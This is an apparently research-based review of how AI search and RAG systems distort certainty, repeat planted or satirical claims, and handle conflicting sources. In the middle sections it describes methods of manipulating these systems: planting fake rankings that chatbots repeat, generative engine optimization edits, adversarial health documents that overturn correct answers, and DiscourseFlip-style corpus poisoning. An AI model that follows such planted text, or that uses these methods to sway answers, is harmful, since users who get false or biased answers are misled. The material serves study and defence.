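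The test closest to a RAG answer used whole documents, including 500 academic abstracts that the models summarised or rewrote. Certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that could be matched to the original, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. People had not checked the judge's assessments on this harder task.

Instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues added requests to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. Together, these lowered distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites of scientific findings. The third request brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance, but this is little help to someone reading a single answer, because about four in ten rewrites still express the wrong degree of certainty.

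### From one trial to people in general

A summary can also overstate a finding without removing a hedge. For example, it can change "those who drank chamomile tea fell asleep sooner", which describes the people in a trial, to "chamomile tea helps adults fall asleep sooner", which describes adults in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped a quantity such as "75% of patients", moved from the past to the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation.

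The odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking for accuracy seems to have made some models generalise more often. Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries under a simple prompt and 80 under a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

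Lowering the temperature had opposite effects in the two studies. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at temperature 0 than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion when the model always chose its top-scoring token. They tested different models and measured different things, so a developer cannot assume a setting that preserves a claim's scope will also preserve its "may". The models in the 2025 study date from March of that year or earlier.

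### Hedges lost before anyone asks

Some systems store a model's notes on a source instead of the source itself. In memory products such as mem0 and LangMem, a language model reads a conversation and writes short standalone "facts", which the search step later returns. If that model drops a "probably", the answering model cannot recover it.

In one of Kwon's tests, mem0 stored the remark "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon" as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". Kwon describes this as turning a hedged remark into a confident fact, but none of the five remarks in the test contains a hedge such as "may" or "probably". Instead, mem0 dropped the speaker and the casual setting, and added a date that makes the remark look like an official record.

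A smaller test of Zep, which stores facts as a network of connections, is better evidence that real hedges disappear. For 11 of 12 fictional people, Zep turned "rumor has it" that the person was promoted into a plain statement that they were. It dropped the speaker from attributed claims in all 12 cases, but it never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact. Zep also keeps the original conversation, so a developer could still retrieve the missing words.

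An obvious fix is to change the note-taking prompt. The default prompt in another of Kwon's tests asked for "durable facts" that a later agent could rely on, which comes close to telling the model to remove doubt. A version that told the model to keep hedges and attributions cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 0.45 to 0.10, and claims that users had stated confidently remained usable. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a more structured design, in which the note-taking model records whether each claim was direct, reported or an assumption, and who made it.

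Authors can also remove caution before a system processes their work. Paywalls often limit a system to an article's abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, rate from 1 to 10 how confidently each section of an article states the main result. In six of eight journals, the model rated the abstract and the conclusions as more confident than the discussion, where authors tend to explain their doubts. The two exceptions covered the humanities and social sciences. The study used only one model and one publisher's journals. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human judgements, because the aim was to see how a language model would interpret the text.

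Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the frequency of hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models became widespread. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with researchers using models that remove hedges while editing, but a comparison over time cannot prove the cause.

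Condensing a source can hide other warning signs. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a language model classify 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which contained misinformation. The model received each video's title and description with one of four versions of the transcript.

| Version of the transcript | Misleading videos judged real (of 64) | Sound videos judged fake (of 10) |
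|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 | 6 |
| Summary by a language model | 32 | 2 |
| Passages found by RAG | 14 | 3 |
| Extracted medical sentences | 9 | 4 |

Shorter versions made the model more trusting of all the videos, which hurt its overall performance because most of them were misleading. The summaries contained fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe" and "I feel that", and fewer words expressing certainty, but more formal hedges, such as "it is considered that". Wake and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that summaries simply sound more certain. They point instead to the loss of emotional and conversational language, and to the greater prominence of technical and institutional terms in the summaries and the RAG passages, which may have made dubious videos look respectable.

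The extracted sentences kept their original wording and showed no significant change in hedging, yet the model missed more misinformation than it did with the full text. In a sample of eight videos, the extraction step found only 22.7% of the relevant sentences. Preserving hedges doesn't help if the system leaves out the surrounding sentences that would have raised doubts. One author labelled all the videos, and only ten were sound, so the figures for sound videos are especially uncertain.

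### Why a second source helped more than a warning

A developer might tag a stored claim as "unverified" if they know it is unconfirmed. Kwon tested this in the access task, first with a false record and then with a correct one. The table shows how often models wrongly granted access with the false record, and how often the tag made them escalate a request that the correct record could have settled.

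| Model | Wrong grants, no tag | Wrong grants, tag | Needless escalation, tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The tag either had little effect or made the models less likely to use any record, including correct ones. An explicit instruction not to trust the record stopped all wrong grants, but the models then escalated every request, even when the record was right.

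Kwon's explanation is that a tag leaves the confident sentence beside it intact, so a model can ignore the tag, whereas "Alice is probably an admin" puts the doubt in the claim itself. This doesn't fit all the results. In one version of the budget task, describing the figure as recorded but "never reconciled" nearly eliminated wrong approvals in all five models. In another, a tag with almost the same wording had little or no effect on GPT-4o mini and Qwen. The exact phrasing and layout seem to matter in ways nobody has yet explained.

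The models did much better with a second source. Kwon gave three of them a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, and told them to check the stored record against it. All three made the right decision every time, without escalating. They also followed the directory when the stored record appeared as a plain fact with no warning.

The log-odds standard suggests why. A warning can reduce the weight of a claim, but it doesn't provide evidence of what is true, so a model with no other evidence must either use the doubtful claim or decline to decide. A second source adds evidence. In this experiment, that evidence was always correct and the prompt called the directory authoritative, which made the choice easy. A model rarely has such guidance when two web pages disagree about chamomile tea.

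## What happens when pages are false, joking or written to sway the answer?

Search assistants sometimes repeat jokes and invented claims as fact, especially when few other pages address the question. News reports show that this happens, but not how often. In controlled tests with health questions, one false document can overturn nearly all of a model's correct answers, and adding an accurate document restores only some of them.

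### Rocks and glue

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, which are generated summaries shown above its ordinary search results. Users soon shared absurd examples. According to Fortune (2024), when a reporter asked about the health benefits of rocks, the overview included the claim that "eating the right rocks can be good for you" because they contain minerals. The apparent source was an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Another overview, on how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, included advice to add a little non-toxic glue to the sauce.

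*AI Overviews*, a blog post by Google's head of search, Liz Reid, attributes the answer about eating rocks to a "data void", a subject on which little good material exists. A geological software company had republished satire about eating rocks, and the overview linked to that copy. It no longer appeared under the original publisher's name, which would have shown it was a joke, but on the website of a company that presumably had expertise in rocks. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

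Google said it worked quickly to fix these problems. iMore's *Google breaks silence over AI search results* quotes the company naming "nonsensical queries and satirical content" as an area for improvement. But Fortune reported in June that the glue answer was still appearing.

Reid also said Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview, Search Engine Roundtable reported. But Google did the counting itself, and an answer can be false without breaking a content policy.

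### A hot-dog champion

In 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether he could plant a claim in AI answers. He published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, he recalls in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who hula-hoop. During the interview, the host searched for it and got an AI Overview praising a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist.

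Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for Germain's subject, which makes it easy to dominate.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself in first place, but the assistant still named Germain. He suspects his BBC article helped him, because it repeated the claim while explaining that it was false, and a few other blogs had repeated it too. His explanation is a guess based on one failed attempt, but it is plausible given how retrievers handle denials and how models respond to repetition.

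Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers, although eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google considers this a clarification of existing rules. According to ForkLog, Google can lower an offending site's ranking or remove the site from the results. A rule against manipulation does little about satire, because satirists are not trying to influence a search engine.

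Germain also found more serious examples. In one, answers about a medical product relied on a fake study that the product's maker had put online. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used planted claims in AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't establish how much of the deception depended on the overviews.

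These cases can't provide a failure rate because reporters select striking failures, and nobody counts the searches that went well. Measuring a rate requires choosing the questions before anyone sees the answers, and the result applies only to questions of that kind. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* reports that in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, nearly double the previous year's rate. Those tests concerned claims already known to be false, and an unknown share of people's questions involve such claims.

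### An audit of 55,393 searches

For 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected trending searches in 19 categories and ran them on Google from a US location in a browser with no history (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The rate was among the lowest for politics, at 7.5%, and among the highest for hobbies, at 46.1%.

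The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The pages supported about 89% of claims and contradicted 4.1%. The researchers could not find the other 7.0% in the text they had collected. They treat the combined 11% as an upper limit because their software could not fully capture forum threads and videos, and some pages may have changed before the researchers saved them.

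WashU (2026), the university's summary of the audit, reports that 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. The figures work out to an average of about 13 claims per overview. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% (0.89¹³) of 13-claim overviews would be fully supported. The unsupported claims are therefore probably concentrated in some overviews, although short overviews would also raise the fully supported share.

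The websites cited in overviews had higher average credibility scores than those on the first page of ordinary results. An earlier study, which used broad credibility categories instead of a continuous score, had found the opposite. But overview claims that cited credible websites were not much more likely to match their sources. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google cannot fix unsupported claims just by choosing better sources.

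The audit measured whether claims matched their sources, not whether they were true. The rocks answer would probably have passed, since a cited page did recommend eating rocks, and so would the hot-dog ranking. Averages over trending searches can also hide subjects on which overviews do badly. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports that problem with some conspiracy theories.

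### Writing pages to be cited

Website owners have an interest in what these systems cite. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for editing a page to make it more prominent in generated answers. They built a dataset of 10,000 queries, each with the top five Google results, and tested their edits on 1,000 held-out queries. For each query, a language model rewrote one randomly chosen source in nine ways, and GPT-3.5 wrote cited answers using all five sources.

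Their main measure of a source's visibility is the share of the answer that cites it, with more weight on earlier sentences:

visibility(c) = Σ [ words in s × e^(−position of s / number of sentences) ] / words in the answer

The sum covers every sentence s that cites source c. If a sentence cites several sources, each is credited with an equal share of its words. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% across all sources in an answer, so five equally visible sources would each score 20%.

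| Edit to the page | Visibility (%) | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | – |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | +28% |
| Add citations | 24.6 | +27% |
| Use technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Add keywords from the query | 17.7 | −8% |

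Aggarwal and colleagues do not consider the gain from an authoritative tone significant. On Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%, and adding statistics raised it to 26.2%.

The shares always add up to 100%, so one site can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added citations to all five sources at once, the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1% on average and the first-ranked page lost 30.3%. They suggest that this could help small publishers compete with large ones, but it could equally help weak sources compete with strong ones, since the edits work without improving the underlying evidence. In a published example about robots replacing workers, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" with no source for the figure.

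A page can gain visibility without changing the answer's conclusion. One query was whether the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team, had ever reached the Super Bowl. Rewriting one source to sound more authoritative raised its visibility by 89.1%, but both versions gave the same answer, that the team never had. Similarly, an assistant might write 20 words about each of the two chamomile trials and conclude that the evidence is mixed. If a quotation in the contrary passage leads it to write 30 words about that trial, the passage's share rises from 50% to 60%, but the conclusion can stay the same.

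This may explain why added references raised visibility here but did not help paragraphs win in ConflictingQA. References give a model more to quote, which helps in a long answer but not in a one-word verdict. The models and prompts also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The experiment also guaranteed every edited page a place in the prompt. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research in this field fixes the retrieved documents in the same way. The gains therefore apply to pages the search step has already found, and an edit that helps a page in the answer could still harm its search ranking.

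*E-GEO* (2025) tested rewrites of product descriptions on five systems and found a strategy that worked across products and systems. When the prompt told the model to flag questionable content, overt manipulation became a disadvantage and the optimised text tended towards ordinary prose. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes legitimate rewriting from adversarial text such as hidden instructions, although both are meant to influence the system.

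### Helpful and harmful health documents

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to test whether false text changes the conclusion. Twenty-two questions were about COVID-19 treatments and 27 were about other treatments, including one on whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already marked web pages for each question as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contradicting the medical evidence). The researchers added adversarial documents, which language models had written to look credible while supporting the wrong answer.

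They asked each question in three ways. The neutral version was "Can dupixent treat eczema?" The drug does treat eczema, so the version leaning towards the right answer began "My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema" and asked how it works. The version leaning towards the wrong answer was "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" For treatments that do not work, they swapped the two templates.

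Six models answered each question without any document and then with one document at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged which side each answer took, and its labels agreed closely with those of a second model. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1's answers that took the correct side. It covers three conditions with human-written evidence or none, and three of the six kinds of adversarial document.

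| Document supplied | Other health, leans right | Other health, neutral | Other health, leans wrong | COVID-19, leans right | COVID-19, neutral | COVID-19, leans wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| Helpful page | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 92.8 |
| Harmful page | 50.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 79.4 | 70.3 | 67.9 |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 71.2 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 89.7 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
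| Helpful page, facts reversed | 39.7 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| New text for the wrong answer | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 15.6 |

A single helpful page nearly eliminated the effect of a misleading question about general health. Text written from scratch to support the wrong answer reduced accuracy the most. With this text and a neutral question about general health, all six models answered correctly at most 4.4% of the time, including GPT-5 at 2.6%. Real harmful pages reduced accuracy much less, perhaps because they weren't written to answer that exact question.

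The models resisted false documents about COVID-19 much better. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them more heavily against pandemic misinformation. Their training data may also have included more text about COVID-19, in which case their answers should be firmer under the log-odds standard.

Accuracy was often highest when the question leaned toward the correct answer and lowest when it leaned toward the wrong one. Amirshahi and colleagues report that this was always the case, but GPT-5 was an exception with a helpful page about COVID-19, scoring 86.0% when the question leaned toward the correct answer and 95.8% when it leaned toward the wrong one. The question templates also differ in more than the user's belief, because only one mentions a doctor and asks for an explanation instead of a verdict.

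### How much an accurate document helps

The researchers next gave GPT-4.1 two documents at once, one helpful and one harmful or adversarial. On general health questions that leaned toward the right answer, a document written from scratch to support the wrong answer had cut accuracy to 1.7%. Adding a helpful document raised accuracy to 39.1% when the helpful one came first and 45.0% when it came second. With another strong type of adversarial document, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 41.1% with the helpful document first and 48.8% with it second. The researchers consider the effect of order minimal because most of the margins of error overlap.

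This protection is far from complete. If the two documents had cancelled each other out, GPT-4.1 would have kept its original accuracy of 92.5%. Its accuracy was below 50%, so the false document outweighed both the accurate page and the model's own knowledge.

With ten passages, accuracy depended heavily on the mix. When eight helpful passages came before two harmful or adversarial ones, accuracy was often 100% for neutral questions and those that leaned toward the correct answer. When eight passages of false text written from scratch came before two helpful ones, accuracy was 4.35% on general health questions that leaned toward the correct answer. The larger group always came first, so the test can't separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of its position. The percentages seem to be based on 23 general health questions and 16 about COVID-19. If so, a single answer would change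 a result by four to six points.

In a more realistic test, a reranker chose the ten passages from the whole collection. About 94% of its choices for general health questions were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of neutral questions correctly. However, the collection had six adversarial documents for every helpful one, and about 77% of its documents were adversarial before any ranking. The reranker made this imbalance worse, but few real collections would start with one so large.

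### Planted documents and readers' opinions

Research on planted documents usually assumes that someone can add text to a collection and that the system will retrieve it. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes someone who can add only a few documents to a widely used source, such as one that volunteers edit, and has no access to the retriever or the language model. It examines opinions across many related questions instead of the answer to one.

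They also ran a user study, in which 51% of participants moved towards the stance the documents supported, and more than 85% either saw no manipulation or misidentified its target. Checking a single answer may not reveal the problem, because each answer can look reasonable while the whole set leans one way. The result depends on the documents getting into the collection and staying there, which a site's editors or a search engine's spam filters might prevent.

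## How can conflicts and the influence of framing be detected?

Software can find many contradictions among retrieved passages, but it also reports some that aren't there. Language models can often detect that an article uses persuasive wording, but they are poor at identifying the specific words. Neither kind of check shows whether a passage changed the answer. A developer can find that out only by changing the passages, asking the question again and comparing the answers.

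### Contradictions between passages

The standard tool for detecting conflicts is an entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Given two texts, it estimates the probabilities that the first supports the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Because it processes both texts together, it can respond to a "not" that barely changes an embedding.

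Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, used such a classifier on medical research. They took six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as whether the drug has side effects, and collected up to 20 abstracts per question from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For every two abstracts, they compared the sentences of one with the sentences of the other and kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. This filter takes advantage of the tendency of embeddings to place a claim near its denial. The classifier then scored the remaining pairs, and the highest score became the score for the two abstracts a and b:

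contradiction(a, b) = highest P(s contradicts t) over the remaining sentence pairs (s, t)

Taking the highest score catches a single contradictory sentence in a long abstract, but it also means one wrong score can decide the result. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of sentence pairs, independently of each other, and 50 pairs pass the filter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

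The published scores suggest that this happened often. Javadi and colleagues averaged each abstract's scores against the other abstracts for the same question, and 56% of abstracts averaged 0.6 or higher. It seems unlikely that so much of the research on ordinary medicines is contradictory, and they do not report comparing the detector with human judgement.

They also had five models answer questions using five abstracts per question, chosen either for relevance and date, for high contradiction scores or for low ones. They report that ROUGE-1, a measure of the words an answer shares with the official medicine leaflet, was 18.2% lower on average with the most contradictory abstracts than with the most relevant, but the scores they list for each model give a drop of about 12%. The drop was about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the loss probably came from using less relevant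 text rather than from contradictions.

### The cost of checking every pair

Comparing every pair of n passages takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five passages and 190 for twenty. A small classifier can do this quickly, but a language model would need a separate request for each pair. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only for the pairs that a small classifier is unsure about, which cut costs by 62% with 90.8% accuracy.

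Some contradictions appear only when three or more documents are considered together. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gives an example about the Smith family. According to the first document, they always take tropical holidays in winter. According to the second, they ski every winter, and according to the third, they take only one holiday a year. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't, unless the Smiths can ski near home. Checking every group of three among twenty passages would take another 1,140 comparisons.

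Gokul and colleagues put a whole set of documents into one prompt and asked a language model whether the set contained a contradiction. They built 1,867 test sets, most with a contradiction written by Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested four models from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. The contradictions these models reported were usually real (high precision), but the models missed many others (low recall). Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved Claude 3 Sonnet's performance by 31% but reduced Llama 3.3 70B's by 26%.

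People found the task difficult too. Two expert annotators read 140 examples, all meant to contain a contradiction. They found a contradiction in 84 of the 100 examples that involved one or two documents, but in only 17 of the 40 that involved three. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but some of the examples may have been faulty. In one published three-document example, the first two documents are identical, so as printed it contains no contradiction.

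Newer models seem to notice disagreement more readily. Naphade found that the four models he tested reported a conflict in about 90% of cases and correctly identified the stance of about 76% of the documents. But every question in GroupQA has documents on both sides, so a model that always reported a conflict would have scored 100% on the first measure. A useful test also needs sets of passages that agree.

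### When a contradiction is only apparent

Two passages can differ without either being wrong, and a classifier that receives only two sentences often lacks the information to recognise this. Wan and colleagues found such cases in ConflictingQA, including the paragraphs about different species of coral snake. In another case, on whether Florida panthers are on the brink of extinction, one paragraph described falling numbers and the other a recovery, and both could have been accurate when they were written.

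Differences in population cause the same problem. The plain and contrary chamomile passages can both be true because they describe different people, but an entailment classifier may treat "those who drank chamomile tea" as the same group in both and report a contradiction. The passages still conflict in stance, since the two trials support different answers to the user's question. A developer has to decide whether the detector should look for factual contradictions or conflicts in stance.

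Cutting text too short creates further false alarms. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different things, such as the founding of a division and the release of a first car. The researchers therefore gave the models a longer extract from each page along with the snippet.

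### Which kind of disagreement is it?

Detecting a disagreement is not enough to determine how a system should answer. Cattan and colleagues sorted 458 queries, with an average of 9.2 search results each, into five types and specified how a system should respond to each type. Two annotators labelled every query separately and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

| Type | Queries | Example | Appropriate response |
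|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, and don't present them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise the sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer, with older ones optional |
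| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source |

The mix of conflict types doesn't represent ordinary searches, because most queries came from datasets known to produce conflicts. The researchers suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines demote it. The *Prison Break* example is also mild, with a page giving the last episode's date as the release date.

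The chamomile trials belong in the third row, so a good answer would report both. If the contrary trial had replaced an earlier, flawed version of the plain one, the fourth row would apply and the assistant should favour the newer result. The two passages would read the same in both cases, so the assistant would need dates or other background to tell which row applies.

When given the definitions and examples, models identified the correct conflict type for between 53.1% (Qwen2.5 72B) and 65.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of queries. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of the models' responses handled the disagreement appropriately. When the prompt included the correct type, this rose to between 88% and 91%.

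The largest improvement was for conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, handled 36.2% of these queries appropriately with the ordinary prompt and 73.3% when it first had to predict the type of conflict. For queries without a conflict, predicting the type first lowered the rate from 78.4% to 74.7%, perhaps because the model invents a debate when it wrongly predicts a conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the responses, including its own, although its judgments matched people's in 89 of the 100 cases checked.

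### Persuasive wording

A detector of persuasive wording can't rely on a list of suspicious words, since honest reporting also cites experts and mentions bad news. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, tested whether six recent models can tell the difference, using 50 English news articles. They define nine "cognitive bias triggers", features of a text that may sway readers through a mental shortcut:

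- repeating a claim
- giving undue weight to the negative
- appealing to the crowd
- using a credential in place of evidence
- stereotyping a group
- idealising the past
- using one victim's story in place of statistics
- treating a coincidence as a cause
- presenting an outcome as if it had been obvious all along

Under their rules, citing a poll counts as an appeal to the crowd only if the writer uses the figure to create social pressure or to imply that disagreeing with the majority would be unreasonable. The sentence about the millions who "already know" that chamomile works would probably count. A statement that 60% of 1,000 surveyed adults found the tea helpful would not, particularly if it mentioned the survey's limits.

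Two annotators, one trained in psychology and one in linguistics, marked the articles separately, and Fettach settled the final labels. Their agreement averaged 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For appeals to the crowd it was only 0.23, although they agreed on 45 of the 50 articles. Each had found such appeals in only three or four articles, so a few disagreements lowered the score sharply.

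The models received a one-line definition of each trigger and, in the condition below, ten annotated articles as examples. Their main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

| Task | Six models | One annotator against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the triggers in an article (F1) | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Naming exactly the right set | 5–13% of articles | 36% of articles |
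| Finding the passages responsible (F1) | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models approach human agreement on the first task. However, some triggers are so common that guessing does well. Repetition, for example, occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. Based on the published counts, a program that reported the four most common triggers for every article without reading it would have an F1 of 0.59. Four of the six models scored no higher than that when they were not given the ten examples.

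The models' errors show that they often responded to a passage's topic or vocabulary instead of what the writer was doing with it. On average, they reported misuse of authority in 30 articles, compared with 19 in the final labels, and undue negativity in 39, compared with 23. For these two triggers and idealising the past, only 9.2% of the passages the models marked matched the labels, and 60.8% were in text with no trigger of any kind. In one article with no triggers, all six models flagged a sentence that credited a fact to a public health agency.

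A RAG system that removed every flagged passage would therefore lose some of its best-sourced text. It could also miss repetition between websites, because the repetition category applies only within a single article. The triggers describe likely effects on human readers, and in the framing experiments, models responded strongly to some kinds of wording and hardly at all to others, so a flag is at most a reason to test whether the wording affects the model.

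### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest such test is leave-one-out removal. The developer records the model's probability of an answer with all the passages D, removes passage j, and asks again:

influence of j = P(yes | question, D) − P(yes | question, D without j)

A positive value means that the passage made the model more likely to answer "yes". The table shows these values for the five chamomile passages, using invented probabilities for a model that gives some weight to repetition.

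| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "yes" | Influence of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.80 | – |
| Without the plain passage | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Without the copy | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Without the hedged passage | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Without the crowd passage | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Without the contrary passage | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Without the plain passage and the copy | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Contrary passage only | 0.15 | 0.65 |

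When passages are removed one at a time, the contrary passage has the most influence and the plain passage has almost none. But the four passages in favour of the tea together raise the probability by 0.65, even though their separate influences add up to only 0.09. When one of them is removed, the others still report the same trial, so the answer hardly changes. In the extreme case, either of two identical passages is enough to produce a "yes", so removing them one at a time gives both an influence of zero.

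A developer can avoid this by removing passages in groups that share a source. An entailment classifier can help form the groups, because two passages that entail each other make much the same claim. It will miss some shared sources, since one article may report details of a trial that another leaves out. Testing every combination of passages would require no grouping, but it takes 2ⁿ runs for n passages, or 32 for five and 1,024 for ten.

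Removing the first passage also moves the second into first place, where it may influence the answer more. To separate the effect of the missing content from the effect of position, the developer can replace the missing passage with irrelevant text of similar length, or repeat the test with the passages in several orders.

Small influences are difficult to measure if a commercial system returns only text, because the developer has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between 0.80 and 0.74 is about 0.06, as large as the crowd passage's influence.

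### Swapping and rewriting

An order swap changes only the positions of the passages. Suppose the model receives just the plain and contrary passages and gives "yes" a probability of 0.66 when the plain one comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The average, 0.58, is a fairer estimate of how the model weighs the two passages than either result alone, and the gap of 0.16 is the effect of order. Five passages have 120 possible orders, so a developer would test a random sample of them.

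Removing or swapping passages cannot separate a passage's facts from its framing, so the developer needs the same-facts rewrite described earlier, along with a control paraphrase that keeps the framing. If deleting the sentence about the millions from the crowd passage lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.75, that sentence appears to account for 0.05 of the passage's 0.06 influence. If a paraphrase that keeps the appeal to the crowd also lowers the probability, to 0.79, then 0.01 of that drop comes from rewording, and the remaining effect of the appeal is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

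Even deleting the sentence doesn't isolate social proof, because the sentence also repeats the claim in words similar to the question. A better comparison would replace it with "Some people ask whether chamomile tea helps you sleep", which keeps the similar wording but removes the appeal to popularity. If the probability stayed at 0.80, the similar wording would explain the effect.

These tests track the answer's conclusion, so they can miss changes in how firmly the answer states it. Belem and colleagues' certainty-distortion measure covers these changes by comparing the answer's certainty with the passage's.

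### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking the model which passages influenced its answer would be much easier, but the credibility ratings that Wan and colleagues collected barely correlated with the paragraphs' win rates. They asked each model to rate the credibility of a single paragraph's source from one to five, and gave examples of pages that people had rated one and five. The mismatch may be partly due to the question, since a model can rate a source as unreliable and still follow it when told to use only the supplied text.

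For 200 questions, Naphade gave Llama 3.1 70B all the documents and asked it directly which one's removal would affect its answer most. He then removed the documents one at a time to find which removal changed the probability of "yes" the most. The model had named that document in only 26% of cases. With about nine documents per question, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not well enough for its reports to be relied on.

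The comparison is uncertain because leave-one-out removal may not have identified the most influential document. Naphade did not test how duplicates affected this method. If no single removal changes the answer much, tiny differences decide which document counts as the most influential. The published prompt also has the model write out its probabilities, and rounding could produce ties. A fairer test would include only questions for which one document, or one group of related documents, clearly changes the answer.

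## What reduces these effects, and at what cost?

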